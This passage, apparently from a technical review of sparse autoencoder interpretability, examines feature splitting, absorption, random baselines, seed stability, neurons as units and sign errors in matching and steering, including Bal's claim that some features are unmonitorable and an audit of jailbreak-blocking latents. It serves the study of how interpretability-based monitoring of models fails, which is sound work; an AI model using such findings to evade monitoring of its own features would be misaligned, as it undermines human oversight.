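Low recall often results from training. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a case from Bricken and colleagues in which a latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Each narrower latent would have high precision but low recall if it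 were still labeled "base64 text".

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists but fails to fire on some of the tokens it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied it in *A Is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, where spelling gives the correct answer for every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words starting with L that fails to fire on "lion" because the dictionary also has a latent for the token "lion".

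A sparsity penalty is enough to produce this. Let $a$ and $b$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $a$ is the direction for "starts with L" and $b$ is the direction for what is specific to "lion". The model's activation is $a$ on most L words and $a + b$ on "lion".

1. With one latent along $a$ and another along $b$, reconstructing "lion" takes both of them, each at activation 1. The L1 penalty is proportional to 2.
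2. If the second latent's decoder direction turns to $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, that latent can reconstruct "lion" alone with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is still perfect, only one latent is active, and the penalty falls to about 1.41.
3. The general latent must now stay silent on "lion", since otherwise the reconstruction would contain $a$ twice. An encoder direction of $a - b$ achieves this. Its dot product with the activation is 1 on other L words and $1 - 1 = 0$ on "lion".

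The general "starts with L" latent still has perfect precision, but it loses recall each time a common word gets its own latent. The label "lion" correctly describes when that word's latent fires, but the latent's decoder direction also contains "starts with L".

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured the loss of recall directly. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In each SAE for Google's Gemini embedding model, they found the latent that best detected inputs starting with "a", and measured its recall separately for different second letters:

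| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 latents had specific latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and their decoder directions also contained some of the "a" direction. Peng and colleagues list no such latent for "ah", where the general latent kept its full recall.

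In the largest SAE, which had 131,072 latents, the general latent regained its recall even though the specific latents were still there. That SAE could also use 128 latents per input, while the one with 2,048 latents could use only 32. When the smaller SAEs could also use 128, the dip in recall disappeared, which suggests that the tight limit on active latents caused it, rather than the total number of latents. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that directions mix when too few latents can fire at once.

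A generous limit may not always prevent absorption. In the three steps above, "lion" always contains $a$ and $b$ in the same proportion, so one latent can reconstruct both. If the proportion varied, a single fixed direction would fit some cases badly, and the general latent would help reconstruct them. Peng and colleagues assume this kind of variation when they prove that large dictionaries recover both general and specific features. The assumption may be least safe for first letters, because a token's spelling doesn't vary between contexts.

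### Tokens and abstract ideas

A latent can pass a detection test because it responds to a single word. For example, the label "expressing uncertainty" would score well on a latent that fires on "maybe". *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* tests how widely the influences on a latent's activation are spread over the preceding text, without using labels or a judge.

Take a passage of $T$ tokens on which the latent fires at the last token with activation $z$, and let $x_t$ be the embedding of token $t$. The influence of each token is the squared length of the gradient of $z$ with respect to $x_t$, meaning how much $z$ responds to a small change there. Dividing by the total turns the influences into proportions, and the nonlocality is their entropy:

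$$J_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_{s} J_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_{t} p_t \log_2 p_t$$

$H$ is 0 if one token has all the influence and 7 bits if 128 tokens have equal influence. The standard procedure averages $H$ over a latent's 32 strongest firings, with 128 tokens of context for each.

When a context-dependent latent was paired at random with a token-dependent one, the context-dependent latent had the higher nonlocality in 73% to 84% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The ranking of latents by nonlocality was also fairly stable across encyclopedia text, maths problems and Python code, with rank correlations from 0.71 to 0.92 depending on the layer and the pair of datasets.

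Comparisons with other tests of abstractness gave weaker support. Latents with high nonlocality were less likely to fire on unrelated text with telltale tokens inserted (a correlation of −0.46), as expected of abstract latents. An abstract latent should also keep firing when a paraphrase preserves the meaning, but high nonlocality went with slightly more such failures (a correlation of 0.27).

The most useful application of nonlocality so far is an audit of latents that other researchers had selected to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Most of the latents that were effective for steering had low nonlocality and responded to position in the prompt, so a label such as "harmful intent" would have been wrong for them. Low nonlocality can show that a label overstates what a latent represents, but high nonlocality can't confirm a label, because a latent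 that draws on a hundred tokens of context may still represent something else. The measure is also averaged over a latent's strongest activations, so it doesn't test the weak ones.

### Baselines with nothing to find

A high label score means little unless a meaningless dictionary would score badly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the token embeddings or leaving them as trained. In others they used the weights from before training began. As a control, they kept the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

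They scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between random and trained versions was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

A random network can produce readable latents because it preserves the identity of its input. The token "lion" always enters as the same vector, and the random layers always transform it in the same way, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on "lion" and is correctly labeled "lion". In the control, "lion" has no consistent vector, so the SAE can't learn such a latent. Heap and colleagues found signs of this in the range of tokens that activated each latent. Latents in later layers of the trained model responded to a wider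 range of tokens, while most latents in the random models kept responding to one or a few tokens at every depth.

A detection score therefore still measures whether a label predicts when an individual latent fires, but the result undermines the inference that a high average score means the SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues make the same point, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. According to a comment in the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks were among those who considered the results valid but partly a product of the automated labelling pipeline. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.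 Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because its concepts are already sparse in the input, as rare words are.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They made three crippled versions. One had its decoder directions frozen at random values, and another had its encoder directions frozen. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder could move during training, but each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens:

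| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the best single latent predicts a known property of the text, such as its language or topic. Guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether swapping latent values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The soft-frozen SAE's label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

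Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, but their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matched trained SAEs on every measure. Across models, layers and SAE types, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen baseline, which did best, is also much less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction still has a component of length 0.6 that can point in any perpendicular direction. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, while a soft-frozen direction can reach about 0.6, nearly thirty times as much. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no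 chance of aligning closely with a given feature, but a latent may not need close alignment to be useful for editing. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves a perpendicular component of about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

The encoder still learns when to fire if the decoder is frozen, so the frozen decoder isn't a random detector. Freezing the encoder is the real test of detection, and this did lower the label scores, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7. That share is still a reason for caution. With tens of thousands of random directions and a learned threshold for each, some will fire on a recognisable kind of text by chance, and a researcher who searches the whole dictionary for the best match to a concept will tend to find them.

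### Whether the same latent comes back

Comparing two dictionaries requires pairing up their latents, since the order of latents is arbitrary. The simplest method takes each decoder direction in one dictionary and finds its highest cosine with any direction in the other. This best-match method can use the same latent repeatedly. If one SAE has separate latents for Monday and Tuesday, and the other has a single latent with a cosine of 0.75 to both, best-match counts both days as found. One-to-one matching gives each latent at most one partner, so it counts only one of them. It usually uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average cosine.

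Most studies count a pair as a match if the cosine is at least 0.7, which is an angle of at most about 46 degrees. A cosine that high is very unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions, but the threshold is still lenient. The football direction in the previous section would pass even though it had goals mixed in, because its cosine with the pure concept was 0.857.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% of latents were shared in SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% in SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Matching each latent to its most similar counterpart gave almost the same result as one-to-one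 matching. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

The overlap in latents between seeds shrank as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds.

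Many of the unshared latents had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87, but its closest match under the other seed had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. So an unshared latent could be noise, but it could also be a real feature that the other SAE lacked the capacity to learn, or part of one of many equally good ways to divide up the same activations. Paulo and Belrose favour the last explanation and call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

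Stability figures also depend on the similarity threshold for counting two latents as a match. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found almost no agreement between seeds for SAEs with 256 active latents per token. About 69% of the latents in those SAEs were dead, but the dead latents didn't explain the low agreement. Replacing the fixed threshold with one based on chance similarity raised the share of matches from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%. The new threshold was the 95th percentile of similarities to random latents, so about 5% of unrelated pairs would pass it, and some of the gain is probably chance.

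Two latents with similar decoder directions don't necessarily fire on the same text. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that dictionaries can look fairly stable between runs while the activations do not. In the first-letter data, the general "a" latent in the SAE with 2,048 latents has a cosine of about 0.92 with its counterpart in the largest SAE, but it fires on only 24% of "ab" inputs, while the counterpart fires on 95%. A latent can even match a feature's direction and never fire on that feature, so a comparison of dictionaries should report activations as well as cosines.

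### Whether there is one right dictionary

Leask and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries don't converge on a fixed set of features. Such convergence would make instability between runs matter less. They tested SAEs of increasing size on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 to see whether the features form a canonical set, which they define as one that is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further.

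SAE stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by inserting latents from a larger one into it. A latent that improves reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information already represented there. On GPT-2, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to improve reconstruction, and those above 0.7 tended to worsen it. The larger dictionaries contained both kinds, and the latents that improved reconstruction showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

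Researchers tested whether latents could be divided further by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split many directions into interpretable parts. For a latent representing Einstein, these included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs, so enlarging the dictionary had sometimes combined concepts instead of separating them.

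Their example of why this happens uses three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents represents a blue square by activating two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one latent for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. A sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary, even though six latents are enough to represent every combination.

Peng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a theory and a set of experiments. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features, and prove that an SAE with the right sparsity recovers the most common ones first. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and $T(m)$ the sum of these shares for all features beyond the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ whenever

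$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. A feature has to be common enough to stand out from everything that the dictionary has no room for. A larger dictionary has a smaller tail, so it should keep the features of the smaller one and add rarer ones.

In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for the Gemini embedding model and 69% of those for the Llama-based embedding model had a one-to-one match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs of the same size trained on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For comparison, at most 15% of the datasets' principal components (their directions of greatest variance) matched, and usually about 1% did.

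The match rates between datasets are in the same range as the 30% and 42% between seeds, so these results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Paulo and Belrose compare their figures with the complete agreement that a unique set of features would imply, while Peng and colleagues compare theirs with the near-zero agreement of principal components. Both find that frequent latents are more likely to recur. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* adds a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and three other SAE types recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

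The figure of about 70% also covers only a small part of the largest dictionaries. About 3,000 directions persist from the 4,096 latents, which is roughly 2% of a dictionary of 131,072. The result is good evidence that common features survive as dictionaries grow, but it doesn't show that the other 98% would reappear in another run. The result also comes from vectors that represent whole texts. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams, where most labelled latents come from, as the natural next test.

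An overcomplete dictionary isn't automatically unique, because different sets of directions can reproduce the same data. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a classical condition that removes part of this ambiguity. If no set of $2m$ or fewer directions is linearly dependent, a vector has at most one description using $m$ of them, since the difference between two descriptions would be a combination of at most $2m$ directions that sums to zero. The paper cites a result that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error meets such a condition, but real SAEs always leave some error.

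The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues also requires every combination of features to occur, at independently varying strengths. If blue and square appear together in many different proportions, a single "blue square" direction can't reproduce them all, so the six-latent dictionary is better. If they always appear at the same strengths, as in the example from Leask and colleagues, the nine-latent dictionary is just as accurate and sparser. Nobody has shown which case is typical of language models, and it may well differ between concepts.

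A latent that recurs in SAEs trained with several different seeds is unlikely to be an accident of initialisation. Its label may still be wrong, because SAEs trained on the same data are prone to the same absorption and mixing, so the same error can recur in each one.

### Neurons as the units

Researchers can avoid the question of which dictionary is right by using units the model already has, such as neurons. A neuron is a single hidden unit in a feed-forward layer, and it doesn't change with an SAE's seed or size. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had largely been mistaken to see neurons as mixtures of unrelated concepts.

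Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines the evidence that had convinced the field that individual neurons are hard to interpret, including work Cammarata had co-authored. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were interpretable, but 99% to 100% became easy to interpret when the architecture was improved and the size and training data stayed the same. Cammarata thinks most neurons that still mix meanings started with one and grew to include related ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

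A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a related Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron and ran experiments to test it. A judge using these descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Within the range where a neuron fires strongly, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

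The 95% figure has the same weakness as the score for the "starts with L" latent, because the comparison was with random text. The simulation result is stronger evidence, since it requires the right activation on each token and measures the effect on the model. Both results mostly concern strong activations. The ablation result suggests that weak ones matter less for explaining the model's ordinary predictions, but a label that holds only for strong activations should come with a threshold. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single function depends on how many weak activations one counts. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

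In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) replied that the conclusions depend on which texts Goodfire used. Interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so explanations should hold up on unusual input. testingthewaters proposes testing them on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, strings of random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks, and suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. SAE labels have rarely been tested this way either, and comparing neurons and latents on the same difficult texts would be fairer than comparing scores from different datasets.

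## The sign of a direction and how it is lost

The matching methods in the previous section compare directions by their cosine. Researchers often drop the minus sign because cosines of 0.95 and −0.95 both mean that two directions lie almost on the same line. But at −0.95, the directions point opposite ways along that line. A latent whose decoder direction points opposite to a feature will normally be inactive when the feature is present, and adding that direction to the model's activations weakens the feature instead of strengthening it.

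### Why a decoder direction has a sign

If a latent could take negative values, its sign would be arbitrary. Multiplying both its activation and its decoder direction by −1 would leave the reconstruction unchanged, because

$$(-f_j)(-d_j) = f_j\,d_j$$

This swap isn't possible in a standard SAE because activations are never negative. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proves that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each correspond to one step of a standard sparse-coding algorithm whose penalty rules out negative activations.

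Training also ties the sign of $d_j$ to the data. At the optimum, $d_j$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[f_j r_j]$, where $r_j$ is the part of the activation that the other latents miss and the weight $f_j$ is never negative. When the latent fires, $r_j$ therefore points, on balance, towards $+d_j$. The text that activates the latent is evidence about $+d_j$ but not about $-d_j$, because the latent normally doesn't fire when the activation moves towards $-d_j$.

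### Lines that take two latents

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out when a standard SAE with a weak L1 penalty uses two opposite latents instead of one for data that vary along a single line. The decoder bias settles at the median of the data, and each side of the median that contains data gets exactly one latent. If a feature is absent from most inputs, the median is the value it takes when absent, so one latent is enough. If a feature is present on most inputs, the median falls inside its range, so it gets two latents with opposite decoder directions.

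In the second case, the negative latent means "less than usual", which isn't necessarily the opposite of the feature. If most text contained some technical vocabulary, one latent would fire on unusually technical text and the negative latent on any text with less technical vocabulary than usual. A poem and a shopping list could both activate the negative latent without having anything else in common.

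In SAEs for GPT-2, Gao and colleagues often found pairs of latents with nearly opposite decoder directions (cosines close to −1) among the ten latents that fired most often. The latent that fired less often in each pair looked uninterpretable. They guessed that training had failed and that this latent was only cancelling spurious activations of the other.

Later evidence suggests that many of these pairs reflect something in the model. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens had a nearly opposite partner, and the trend held in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 and in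 both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

### Where the sign gets lost

The most common way to lose the sign is to match latents to features on the absolute cosine. Suppose one latent in a dictionary has a cosine similarity of −0.95 with a feature and another has 0.90. Matching on the absolute cosine selects the first, although only the second writes in the feature's direction. Absolute cosines are appropriate for latents that can take negative values, since these can write in both directions, but the latents in a standard SAE are never negative.

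Multiplying two cosines can also hide their signs. To find opposite pairs, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues multiplied the cosine between two latents' encoder directions by the cosine between their decoder directions. Two values near −1 give a product near 1, but so do two values near 1, so a pair of duplicates would score as highly as a pair of opposites. They had to check separately that the SAEs contained no such duplicates.

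Some target directions have no meaningful sign. A principal component is a direction along which the data vary a lot, and the variance is the same along $v$ and $-v$, so the software returns one of them arbitrarily. In Gemma 2, one opposite pair of latents consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component. The software's arbitrary choice determines which latent of the pair has a positive cosine with that component.

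The sign of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, depends on which class the researcher codes as 1. A probe for "formal" and a probe for "informal" trained on the same texts are the same vector with opposite signs. For both probes and principal components, the researcher can set the sign by comparing average projections onto the direction. If texts with the concept have a lower average than texts without it, the researcher should flip the direction before matching.

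The sign can also get lost when researchers report an experiment's result. Suppose the logit for "ice" is 5.0 normally and 3.5 after ablating a latent. Baseline minus ablated gives +1.5, and ablated minus baseline gives −1.5, but both mean that the latent supports "ice". If the measured output is the model's loss, the signs reverse, because removing a helpful latent raises the loss. Researchers usually report steering effects as the steered value minus the baseline. If they also report ablation effects as the ablated value minus the baseline, a latent that supports "ice" has a negative ablation effect and a positive steering effect. A reader who doesn't know the convention could mistake this agreement for a contradiction, and the same mistake would invalidate any check of whether predicted and realised effects agree in sign.

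### One line, two features

A one-dimensional example shows how these errors combine. Let the model's activation be a single number $h$. The positive feature sets $h$ to +1, the negative feature sets it to −1, and the two never occur together. The model's output for the positive feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, and its output for the negative feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. The SAE has one latent, with encoder and decoder directions of +1 and no biases, so the latent's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$.

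| Test | Positive feature | Negative feature |
|---|---|---|
| Signed match with the decoder direction | +1 | −1 |
| Absolute cosine | 1 | 1 |
| Latent's activation when the feature is present | 1 | 0 |
| Change in the feature's output after ablation | −1 | 0 |
| Change in the feature's output after steering by +1 from $h = 0$ | +1 | 0 |
| Change in the feature's output after steering by −1 from $h = 0$ | 0 | +1 |

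A researcher who matched on absolute cosine would count both features as recovered. For the negative feature, the direction is exactly right except that its sign is flipped. Ablation would have no effect, because the latent is already at zero, and steering by +1 would have no effect either. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the direction has nothing to do with the feature.

Steering by +1 gives zero only because the output can't go below zero. A language model's logits have no lower limit, so steering in the wrong direction would usually lower the relevant ones. But some measures, such as how often the generated text mentions a concept, can't fall below zero. If the concept never appears without steering, steering away from it leaves the measure at zero, just as a direction with no effect would.

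Steering by −1 works, but it doesn't use the latent as the SAE does. The researcher has to add $-d$ to the model's activations directly or set the latent to a negative value, which its encoder can't produce.

### Bal's experiments

Bal found this situation in trained networks. The toy model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

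Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The training loss gives each successive feature less weight, so the model dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on $h$ and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the highest absolute cosine. One SAE used 4 latents per input and recovered the features well. Another was deliberately degraded by using 13 latents per input, although only about one represented feature is active on a typical input.

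Bal then ran two interventions on each match and measured their effects on the toy model's output. For ablation, Bal presented a feature alone, set the matched latent to zero, and divided the drop in that feature's output by the average absolute change in the other outputs. Bal calls this ratio the specificity, and a value near 1 means the intervention affects the target no more than it affects the other outputs on average. For steering, Bal started from inputs without the feature, forced the latent on, and compared the rise in the feature's output with the changes in the other outputs.

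The first version of the steering code always pushed the latent towards +1. Bal tested it on a small model in which the matched latent pointed against the feature, with a weight of −0.82. The measured effect of steering was exactly 0.0, because the push moved the output ReLU into the range where it returns zero, as in the fifth row of the table above. Bal changed the matching code to return the absolute cosine and the sign separately, and made the sign a required input for steering.

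#### What the 77% measures

In Bal's degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched pairs (77%) had a latent that never fired when the feature was present. In the abstract, Bal describes this as "up to 77%" of the features that passed a recovery threshold of 0.90, but the figure covers all 22 pairs, whether or not they passed. Only about 11% of features passed at this setting in the original experiments, which is two or three out of 22, and Bal identifies just one of the 17 as having passed. Most of the 17 were poor matches that the usual threshold would already have rejected.

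Bal later retrained both SAEs with a deterministic procedure and counted only matches above 0.90. In the good SAE, all 22 features passed, and 2 of their latents never fired (9%). In the degraded SAE, 18 passed, and 3 of their latents never fired (17%). These are the figures to cite, but they are not stable rates either. Recovery in the degraded SAE rose from about 11% to 82% with nominally the same configuration, and Bal attributes this to the new procedure arriving at different weights. Even running the same code on Windows instead of Linux changed the number of latents that never fired from 3 of 18 to 4 of 19.

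#### Writing a feature without reading it

Each of the five silent matches in the deterministic run occurred because the toy model had stored two features in almost exactly opposite directions, and one latent was the best match for both. For example, latent 78 in the good SAE had a signed match of almost 1 to feature 1 and −0.9997 to feature 8. It fired every time feature 1 was present, and ablating it removed that feature with a specificity of 535. It never fired on feature 8, so ablating it had no effect on that feature. But when Bal steered with the correct negative sign, the output for feature 8 rose with a specificity of 310.

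The other four cases had steering specificities from 143 to 261, and their ablation effects were again exactly zero. The median steering specificity was about 38 in the good SAE and 17 in the degraded one, so these latents were among the best for steering. Bal therefore separates two kinds of failure. A latent is read-inert for a feature if the latent never fires on that feature, and write-inert if steering along its decoder direction doesn't move the feature. All five latents were read-inert but not write-inert.

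High steering scores are expected here because, with a signed match of −0.9997, $-d$ is almost exactly the feature's direction, and adding it is nearly the same as adding the feature. The more useful finding is that a latent can have an almost perfect absolute cosine with a feature and still never fire on it.

Bal goes further and calls these features unmonitorable, because the SAE learned only one latent for each shared line and better training wouldn't change this. The evidence for this is weak. Both sides of such a line contain data, so by Dorrell's argument an optimal SAE would give it two latents, and 128 latents are more than enough for each of the 22 features to have its own. Dorrell's result is for an L1 penalty and may not hold for TopK. Either way, matching on absolute cosine would hide a second latent if its absolute cosine were even slightly below 0.9997.

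Bal's reconstruction errors also suggest that other latents covered these features. If nothing reconstructs a feature that is present on 5% of inputs, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a direction of length about 1, it adds $0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.017$ to the average squared error. Two such features would add about 0.033. In the original runs, where the good SAE also had two silent matches with near-perfect cosines, Bal reports a total error of about 0.011. So the matched latents couldn't be used to monitor these features, but one or more other latents probably could have been. The obvious way to look for them would be to search by signed cosine.

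The evidence is also narrow. The five cases involve only three distinct pairs of features, because Bal trained both SAEs on the same toy model. The deterministic run used one seed per SAE, and one independent researcher did the whole study.

#### The GPT-2 census

Bal also ran the audit on a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, from beekeeping to cryptography, Bal wrote eight prompts about the concept and eight that were not about it, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Because such directions are rough estimates, Bal lowered the threshold for a match to an absolute cosine of 0.5. Seven concepts matched a latent, and one of the seven matched latents never fired on its concept. With so few matches, the true share of matched latents that never fire on their concept could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%.

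One latent was the nearest match for 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The cosines ranged from 0.30 to 0.70 in absolute value, and some were positive and others negative. Bal suggests that the dictionary may have too few directions to separate these concepts, and that the estimated concept directions may also share something unrelated to the concepts. When Bal generated some of the prompts from a template, more concepts shared a nearest latent, so the wording of the prompts accounts for at least some of the overlap. This latent cannot be interpreted as a detector of all eight concepts, because its decoder direction points away from some of them.

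### Steering vectors with negative components

Sign also matters when researchers use an SAE to interpret a direction found in another way. Researchers often make a steering vector by running pairs of prompts through the model, one showing a behaviour and one not, and averaging the differences between their activations. Some have put the resulting vector $v$ through the SAE's encoder to see which features it contains, with mixed results. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi explained why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024).

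Write each activation as the SAE's sum of decoder directions plus an error, and subtract. The decoder bias cancels, leaving

$$v = \sum_i \big(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\big)\, d_i + \text{error}$$

where $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ are the latent's average activations on the positive and negative prompts. The coefficient is negative for every latent that fires more strongly on the negative prompts. Mayne and colleagues studied a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative ones. The encoder can't return a negative value, so it gives these latents an activation of zero, and they appear to play no part in the steering vector.

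A negative coefficient can also show up as a positive one on the wrong latent. Latent 14004 fired strongly on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector moves activations away from its direction. Latent 3517 hardly fired on either set of prompts, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of latent 14004. The steering vector therefore moves activations towards latent 3517's direction, and the encoder gave that latent a positive activation. Someone reading this output would label the steering vector with a latent that was almost irrelevant to the prompts used to compute it.

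The encoder's bias causes a separate problem. Ordinary activations share a large component regardless of the text, and one purpose of the bias is to offset it. The subtraction that produces the steering vector removes this component, so the bias has nothing to offset. Latent 4888 activated at 95 on the corrigibility vector and 89 on a vector of zeros, so almost all of its activation on the corrigibility vector came from the bias. Making the steering vector longer didn't help because it didn't restore the missing component.

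Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative prompts separately and subtracting the latent activations, a remedy the formula also suggests. The encoder then receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences can be negative. The researchers had not yet tested whether a vector built this way steers as well as the original, and encoding twice introduces reconstruction error twice.

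### Latents that can be negative

Another response is to let latents take negative values. Zhu and colleagues argue that standard SAEs split natural opposites, such as male and female, into separate latents. Their AbsTopK SAE keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values. They show one latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. On the four language models they tested, AbsTopK usually reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that AbsTopK reconstructed worse than TopK on Pythia-160M and an image model. Differences in training may explain the disagreement.

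Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each latent two thresholds. The latent is positive above the upper threshold, negative below the lower one and zero in between, and it uses the same decoder direction for both signs. They compared this design with an ordinary gated SAE, which calculates separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. They tested both at three places in Pythia-1B and three in SmolLM3-3B, with 64 latents active per token. With half as many latents, the signed version had far fewer dead latents, and its explained variance ranged from 0.8 percentage points lower to 2.2 points higher than the ordinary version's. Depending on the place and model, 8% to 77% of its latents fired often enough with both signs to measure each sign separately.

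This is good evidence that signed latents use a dictionary's capacity more efficiently, but it doesn't show that the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings. Suppose two features never occur together, are equally common, and have directions of length 1 with a cosine of $c \leq 0$. The best single line through them misses a share of their squared length equal to

$$\frac{1 + c}{2}$$

which is zero if the directions are exactly opposite and one half if they are at right angles. Training therefore favours pairing features whose directions are opposed, whatever their meanings. When latents are scarce, it may pair features that aren't even close to opposite directions.

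#### The blinded audit

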